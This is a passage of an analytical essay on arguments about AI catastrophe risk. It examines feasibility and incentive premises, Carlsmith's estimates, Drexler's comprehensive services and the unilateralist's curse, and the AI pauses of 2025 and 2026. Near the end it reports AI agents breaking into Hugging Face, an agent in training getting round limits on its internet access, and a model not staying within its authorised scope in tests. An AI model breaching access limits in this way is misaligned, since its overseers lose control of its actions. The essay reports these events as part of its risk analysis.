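| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist's position unreasonable given the difficulties each story faces. To use round numbers, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance must be 90% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%.

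Three of the five people give a technical plateau, the top row, a probability of 10% or less. If the alignment fan raised that figure to 50% and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would fall from 21.6% to 12%. At 90%, it would be 2.4%. A 10% chance of a plateau may well be sensible over thousands of years, but that doesn't justify using the same figure for this century.

### Grossi's criticism and the replies

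Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but criticises the habit of filling it with 50% for whatever one knows nothing about. He points out that there are two ways to oversee powerful AI, one that relies on aligned AI and one that does not. Once alignment has failed, only the second is left. If the two ways were equally likely, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half.)

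Unknown survival stories instead lower the estimated risk. Adding one layer for "anything else" with a 50% chance of success halves the risk to about 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. People who are equally ignorant can therefore arrive at estimates from 0.4% to more than 9%, depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

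The same applies to a technical plateau. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give a plateau a 50% chance. If they then list a lack of data, a lack of electricity and the need for a new design as separate barriers, each with a 50% chance of being fatal, the chance that the technology will be feasible drops to 12.5%, even though they have learned nothing new. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions are vulnerable to a similar effect, though they gave reasons for their numbers rather than assigning 50% to each condition.

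Grossi also describes feedback between the layers. For example, an accident could frighten people into trying to ban powerful AI, and research funding could disappear. If somebody built it anyway, more slowly and largely by letting AI improve itself, people would understand the system less well than they would have without the attempted ban, so oversight would be more likely to fail. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where he thinks accidents may have delayed research that would have led to safer reactors.

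Cappelen and colleagues replied to their critics in December 2025, answering four other commentaries but not Grossi's. By their summary, none of the four commentators argues for a technical plateau. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc says that all his objections are to the second premise. He argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as nation-states do. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred consider whether unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest has usually delayed automation, not stopped it. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh focuses on harms that build up gradually.

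The fourth critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, argued that the list of survival stories is incomplete, so multiplying the probabilities that each one fails gives only an upper bound on the risk. The list omits, for example, the possibility that aligned AI systems might keep misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the bound is much too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has any experience of extremely powerful AI.

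Carlsmith's figure errs in the other direction. He multiplies the conditions for one kind of catastrophe, and since a catastrophe could happen without all of them, his product is a lower bound. The two methods treat doubts about feasibility in the same way, however. In both, the chance that the technology will be feasible multiplies everything else. The same is true in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the formula

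p(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that transformative AI arrives, *p*<sub>2</sub> that it then takes over, *p*<sub>3</sub> that it is misaligned, and *p*<sub>4</sub> that people cannot correct it even though it is aligned. Halving *p*<sub>1</sub> halves the result. Like Cappelen and colleagues' first premise, *p*<sub>1</sub> depends on both what people will be able to build and what they will choose to build.

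### What each reason can support

The LessWrong post assumes feasibility to save time, which is a good reason to leave out an argument for it but not evidence that the argument would succeed. A reader can conclude only what follows if the premise is true, and must weight that conclusion by the probability they already gave the premise. Carlsmith makes this easy by giving a separate probability for each premise. A reader who replaces his 65% with 20% can work out that the overall probability falls to about 1.6%. The LessWrong post gives no number, so a reader cannot tell how much they are being asked to grant.

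Authors also skip arguing for the premise because they expect their readers to accept it already. They can persuade those readers that people will try to build superintelligent agents by showing that people will have strong reasons to do so once it is feasible. The readers' agreement is weaker evidence that the premise is true. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about these questions are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and he expects this to distort his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. Philosophers who write commentaries on a paper about AI and human extinction are probably selected in a similar way. The surveys of AI researchers are better evidence, since most respondents had not thought much about the subject, but the respondents disagreed widely about dates.

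An author who draws only a conditional conclusion does not need the feasibility premise. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional that could be true even if superintelligence is impossible to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also does not assume that anyone will develop AGI, and keeps its arguments about autonomous, power-seeking systems conditional. Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters" is different because it sets aside wars and bans but not a lack of ability.

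Engineers can use conditional conclusions to learn what to avoid, and researchers can test them to some extent on weaker systems. But these conclusions do not support a recommendation until somebody estimates how likely the condition is. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. That would require large sacrifices, and a reader who accepts the conditional but gives feasibility a probability of one in a million has no reason to support the policy.

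High stakes can justify precautions against an unlikely event, as Rabi pointed out to Fermi. How unlikely the event can be depends on what the precautions cost. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that Carlsmith's probabilities for his other five premises are right.

| Chance that APS systems will be feasible | Risk of catastrophe | The programme is worth its cost if the catastrophe is at least |
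|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.1% | 200 times as bad as paying for the programme |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1,300 times as bad |
| 1% | 0.08% | 13,000 times as bad |

The end of humanity would be far more than 13,000 times as bad as paying a few hundred researchers, so even a person who puts the chance that superintelligent agents are feasible at 1% should probably support a small programme. A worldwide ban on AI research would sacrifice far more, including new medicines, so whether the chance is 1% or 65% could determine whether a ban is justified. The argument from stakes therefore supports cheap preparation at almost any probability that isn't tiny. It doesn't support predicting that anyone will build such systems, because a disaster isn't more likely just because it would be worse.

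A precautionary principle also requires an estimate of likelihood. Cappelen and colleagues quote Vredenburgh's version, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that carry "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm", so someone has to judge whether the likelihood is suitable. Vredenburgh points out that this is especially hard when the danger grows slowly, since no single year of AI development may look dangerous enough to stop. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year makes later development harder to stop, because people come to depend on AI, and that decision-makers should count this effect too.

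### What it costs to skip the argument

An argument that begins by granting the feasibility premise gives a reader who rejects it no reason to reconsider. Someone convinced by Landgrebe and Smith will put roughly zero in Carlsmith's first row, and nothing in the next 40 pages can change the total. Such a reader may also conclude that people who worry about AI have no reply, when there are several. The premise can go undefended for a long time because critics tend to write about the premises an author has defended. Cappelen and colleagues devoted only a short section to the technical plateau, and the commentaries they answered were about other things.

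Different survival stories call for different policies. Cappelen and colleagues write that if there is a technical plateau, safety researchers should concentrate on less dramatic problems, such as misinformation and systems that malfunction. A government that instead funds work on superintelligence is betting, perhaps unknowingly, that superintelligence can be built.

Another danger is that the system shown to be feasible may not be the one that people have reasons to build. The human brain is good evidence that some intelligent agent is physically possible, and Chalmers relied mainly on copying it. But a company that wants a tireless assistant may have little use for a copy of a person, who would need time off and might want a different job. The incentives in the LessWrong post are for an agent that wants what people want. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some kind of superintelligent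 agent will be feasible this century, but only a 50% chance that the kind people want will be, and a 90% chance that people would build that kind if they could. The chance that they build it is then 50% times 90%, or 45%, rather than the 72% we would get by starting from 80%. People might still build another kind by mistake or out of curiosity, but that would need a separate argument.

Carlsmith deals with part of this problem by using the same definition in both premises and a broad sense of "incentives". If people want tables and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table to burn. Similarly, people could have incentives to build strategically aware planners only because they were the cheapest way to get other work done.

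Carlsmith also considers how people might get that work done without such systems. A company could automate its chief executive's planning with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into tasks. No single program would pursue the company's earnings, but together they would form a system that did. People could keep a check on this system by doing some of the steps themselves, such as approving the plans. Carlsmith thinks competition may push companies to remove these people because they are slow. Still, he notes that the argument "humans do this task by using that ability, so machines will need it too" has a poor record, which is one reason he gives the incentive premise a probability of 80% rather than higher.

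The premises also depend on each other. Cappelen and colleagues say in a note that AI science needs investment, talent and suitable norms as well as the right facts about algorithms. They let the reader decide whether research that fails for lack of money counts as a technical or a cultural plateau. Investment depends on what companies and governments expect to gain, so the incentives in the second premise help determine whether the first is true.

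In a simple case, there is a 50% chance that people will have strong incentives to build superintelligent agents. If they do, they will spend heavily on research, and there is an 80% chance that such agents will be feasible by 2100. If they don't, research will be slow and the chance is 20%.

| | Feasible | Not feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Weak incentives | 10% | 40% | 50% |
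| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The chance that both premises are true is 40%, as shown in the top left of the table. An author who considers each premise separately will multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%, which is too low because the chance of strong incentives is 80% (40 ÷ 50) if the agents are feasible. Granting the feasibility premise for the sake of argument therefore makes the incentive premise more likely, since people who have learned to build these agents probably wanted them.

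Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes the earlier premises, as it should. But he warns that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if those premises were true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are. To check for this, he restated his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

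Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that early systems turn out dangerous. If they do, frightened investors and governments cut funding, and the chance that superintelligent agents will be feasible by 2100 is 40%. Otherwise it is 80%. The overall chance of feasibility is then 60%, and multiplying that by the 50% chance of danger gives 30%. But the chance that the agents are both feasible and dangerous is only 20%. In Grossi's story of the failed ban, the figure would rise again, because the systems that did appear would be harder to control.

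It is therefore hard to predict whether the product of separately chosen probabilities will be too high or too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of their main parameters as disputed. An author can reduce the problem by describing a few whole scenarios, such as a century of heavy investment and a century of light investment, and estimating what happens in each. But that requires discussing what would make superintelligent agents feasible, which authors hope to avoid by taking the premise as given.

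## From "can be built" to "will be built"

Even if the feasibility premise is true, someone will build a superintelligent agent this century only if they want to, nobody stops them, and they have enough time left to finish. The incentive premise covers only the first of these conditions.

### Why people would want an agent

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate science, engineering and strategy. He argues that they will have three reasons to do it with systems that make plans and understand how power works.

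The reason he trusts most is that such systems are useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all require getting a particular result in a complicated setting that allows little trial and error. A system that can predict the effects of its actions and choose accordingly has a great advantage in these tasks. Planning may even help a system that only answers questions, since it has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

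Another reason is that planners may be the easiest systems to make with the available techniques. Most jobs provide too little data to train a separate system for each, so developers may prefer one system that learns new jobs from a few examples. They might build such a system by training agents in simulated worlds full of other agents, then adjusting them for particular jobs. Training on internet text also makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

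Lastly, planning could appear without anyone aiming for it. If planning is a good way to predict text, a system trained hard enough to predict text may start to plan internally, and its developers may not be able to tell.

Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and other valuable tasks may not either. Specialised systems often work better than general ones and have less need for a broad view of the world. The dangers of agents may push developers towards safer designs, and some developers may hesitate to make systems that could deserve moral concern. Finally, most AI systems in 2021 either did not plan or had no strategic awareness, which might indicate what kinds of systems would be in demand later.

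That last doubt is weaker now than when it was raised. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The coding agents on sale in 2026 support this claim. However, they mostly work on tasks people set, so they show demand for agents that follow instructions for hours or days. We can still only guess whether there is demand for an agent that runs a company for years.

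### Services instead of an agent

Carlsmith writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if agents were not uniquely useful. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks they aren't. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together can do any task at a superintelligent level, although no single system is a general agent.

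In his account, researchers automate AI development piece by piece. Each new tool speeds up the making of the next, so improvement accelerates as Good predicted, but in the development process rather than inside a machine that rewrites itself. Eventually the tools can produce a new service for nearly any task on request. The collection is then as general as any AGI, because it can develop whatever ability it lacks.

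This picture includes agents as products. A self-driving car pursues a limited goal, and it learns from the whole fleet's experience through updates that its maker can test before release. Drexler sees "no compelling value" in a general agent that improves itself and pursues goals across the world. A medical institute that wanted to cure cancer, for example, would use different systems to model cells, propose experiments and assign laboratory time. The law would require people to oversee the clinical trials in any case.

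Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still finds this picture useful. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that the first really powerful AI would be a collection of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. But Drexler also doubted that developers would get good results by training a single undifferentiated system for very different tasks, whereas today's language models write code, translate and discuss philosophy with the same network.

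The standard reply is that agents will outcompete anything that has to wait for a person. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools that only inform human decisions will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act on their own and learn from the results. Carlsmith quotes his point that customers would rather be at their destination than have good advice about the route.

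How much a human in the loop slows a system down depends on how often the person has to step in. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 steps that take one second each. A system working alone finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends a minute approving every step, the task takes about 17 hours. If the person approves only the overall plan and nine important decisions, it takes about 27 minutes.

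Drexler accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading will push people to hand over split-second tactical decisions. He argues that strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead give people several excellent options to choose from. Governments, for example, spend years planning nuclear strategy, yet the plans allow for an immediate response. This answers Gwern's point about speed well, but it is a weaker answer to his point about learning, because a system that practises making long-run decisions may become better at them than one that only offers advice.

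Drexler concedes that services that can develop any AI system can develop a general agent. He thinks this will probably happen "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. He hopes that superintelligent services will come first and help people to manage the agents. He also sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect superintelligent agents to come later than superintelligence itself, but not to expect that nobody will ever build one.

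### One builder is enough

The technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) is a general reason to expect restraint to fail. It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that no capability depends on one research programme, because even if nobody funds the direct route, progress in other fields will eventually make the capability so easy to obtain that a tiny effort is enough.

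Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false, because some technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. He also sets no date, and says that people who obtain a capability need not use it. So even if the conjecture is true, it supports the feasibility premise but not its deadline. The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. If a collection of services can cure diseases and design spacecraft, people can have those capabilities without ever building a superintelligent agent.

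The unilateralist's curse, which the LessWrong author relied on, comes closer to a prediction that somebody will build a superintelligent agent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but only one person had to think it harmless for it to happen. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

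If *N* actors decide independently and each has a probability *p* of going ahead, then

P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If ten actors are able to build a superintelligent agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, even though each actor will probably hold back.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from honest mistakes. Every actor in their model wants what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the value of the project by a random amount. If the project's true value is one standard deviation of these errors below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Companies and governments also expect private gains from superintelligence, such as profits or military power, so their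 *p* could be higher than in this model.

Two features of superintelligence weaken the model. The first is cost. If only three actors can afford the project, the chance that someone builds it falls from 65% to 27%. The second is that an expensive project needs suppliers, and any of them can refuse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse works in reverse when a single party can block a project. If a builder depends on five irreplaceable suppliers and each has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

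The other is shared information. AI companies read the same papers and hear about the same accidents, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose the evidence they all see has a 20% chance of looking reassuring. If it does, each of ten actors has a 42% chance of going ahead, and otherwise a 2% chance. Each actor's overall chance is still 10%.

| Actors, each with a 10% chance of going ahead | Chance that at least one does |
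|---|---|
| Ten, deciding independently | 65% |
| Ten, sharing evidence as in the example | 35% |
| Three, deciding independently | 27% |
| Ten who always reach the same decision | 10% |

Sharing information does not always produce agreement, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Sometimes the dispute is about disclosure itself, as it was when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report.

Cost is less likely to deter every actor over a long period. If three actors each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead in every decade, the chance that at least one does so within five decades is 79%. More actors will also be able to afford the project as computing gets cheaper. People who expect restraint to last until 2100 therefore need to identify something, such as a law or a strong taboo, that would keep every actor's chance of going ahead very low.

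### Technologies that people have left alone

Many writers think that if people can build superintelligent agents, they will. We can call this view the inevitability thesis. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, says that agency "seems inevitable" and finds it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI.

Human reproductive cloning is a counterexample to the general rule that people do whatever they can. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced two cloned macaques in 2018. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never gave any evidence. Dozens of countries ban cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it.

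High cost can't explain why no one seems to have cloned a human, because cloning needs only a laboratory. If 100 laboratories could do it and decided independently, each one's probability of trying, *p*, would have to be below 0.7% for it to be more likely than not that none tried. So laws and disapproval can apparently keep *p* very low in many places at once.

But human cloning is easy to forgo. Few people want a cloned child, the attempt would probably harm the child, and a country that allows it gains no advantage over one that doesn't. Superintelligent agents could bring wealth and military power, so the temptation to build them would be much greater. We also don't know whether anyone could clone a person safely today, perhaps because the bans have kept people from learning how.

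Restraint has failed in human gene editing. Scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. One optimist was enough to break the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But a Chinese court sent him to prison and no rush of imitators followed, so a taboo can survive being broken.

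Bostrom and colleagues describe a different kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. It shows that competing scientists can all stop for several months, but it was always meant to be temporary.

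### Calls and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. Companies and governments took much milder steps over the following year.

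Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. So fear of rivals weakened the pledge before the company had to act on it.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters later relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised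 scope in tests. About seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up time and probably money because of specific failures. But each pause was a delay that the company chose and could end on its own.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and according to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Outside evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check. Neither company committed to stopping on its own, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

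The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with six technology companies, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are rules for how companies develop superintelligence, written on the assumption that they will try. CBS News reported that Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

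A delay of months hardly affects what people will build by 2100. Only a prohibition that lasted for decades and covered every country able to do the work would make a large difference. No such prohibition emerged in these two years, but a year is a short time to judge whether one will come. Most bans on human cloning came after Dolly the sheep was cloned, and governments may likewise wait for a more alarming AI system before they act.

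### How much of the century is left

The LessWrong author expects somebody to build a superintelligent agent "pretty soon" after it becomes possible. Suppose this means a 50% chance within ten years and, if nobody has built one by then, a 50% chance in each further ten years. If the agent becomes feasible *t* years before the end of 2100, the chance that somebody builds it by that date is 1 − 0.5<sup>*t*/10</sup>. With strong restraint, it might take 50 years to reach a 50% chance instead of ten.

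| Feasible from the start of | Built by the end of 2100, weak restraint | Built by the end of 2100, strong restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2041 | 98% | 56% |
| 2071 | 88% | 34% |
| 2096 | 29% | 7% |

If the agent becomes feasible only in the 2090s, the feasibility premise is true, but probably no one will build it by 2100, even if hardly anyone objects. Developers need time to raise money, build data centres and test the agent.

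As a result, two people can agree on the premise and still disagree about how likely the agent is to be built. Suppose both have 75% credence in the premise. One puts 40 points of that on the agent becoming possible to build in 2041, 20 on 2071 and 15 on 2096, and the other puts 10, 20 and 45 on the same dates. With weak restraint, the first should think there is a 61% chance that somebody builds the agent this century, and the second only about 40%. Multiplying a single figure for feasibility by a single figure for "built if feasible" hides this difference.

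Restraint is also more likely to hold over a shorter period. It has to last sixty years in the top row of the table but only five in the bottom row.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Some people treat the prediction as a reason to build the agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people will make AI agents anyway because researchers love making things. It then considers whether to speed up research on agents and slow down work on language models that are good at planning. On this view, it would be better for powerful agents to arrive before there is much ready-made planning ability for them to use.

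A prediction that superintelligent agents will be built can't by itself justify helping to build them. Being sure that thieves will empty a shop is not a reason to join them. The argument also needs the claim that taking part will improve the result. The best version of this claim is that a careful builder can take the place of a careless one.

A careful company might reduce the risk of catastrophe by joining the effort to build a superintelligent agent, but whether it would depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that if the company stays out, there is a 70% chance that others build such an agent and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, for a total risk of 14%. If the company joins, the added competition raises the chance that someone builds one to 85%. If the company's care lowers the chance of catastrophe from such an agent to 15%, the total risk falls to about 13% and joining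 helps. If its care lowers that chance only to 18%, the total rises to about 15% and joining does harm. People who work at such a company have an obvious temptation to believe the figures that favor joining.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Two companies might each prefer that both stop, but continue because each expects the other to continue. Each is then right that someone else will do it anyway, because the other company is acting on the same prediction.

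Joseph Rotblat's story, as Bostrom and colleagues tell it, shows how such reasoning can go wrong. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He was right that other scientists had made the same discovery. But he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

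Bostrom and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the risk that somebody will go ahead. They propose a principle of conformity: an actor who finds that most others in the same position would hold back should usually hold back too, even if they disagree. One way to apply it is for the actor to imagine being the only one in favour and ask why, since the most likely explanation is often that they have made a mistake.

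*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to others with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too obedient for other reasons. A further reply is that a society can usually recover from a maverick's mistake, but might not recover from a mistake with superintelligence.

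Drexler rejects the argument for racing in "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race" (*AI Prospects*, 2025). He holds that AI's course and military uses are so uncertain that countries would be safer seeking stability through cooperation. Rivals may refuse to cooperate, and a government that stopped alone could end up at their mercy. But a government or company that builds only because others would has a reason to support an enforceable agreement that binds them all. If it opposes an agreement it could trust, it must have some other reason for building.
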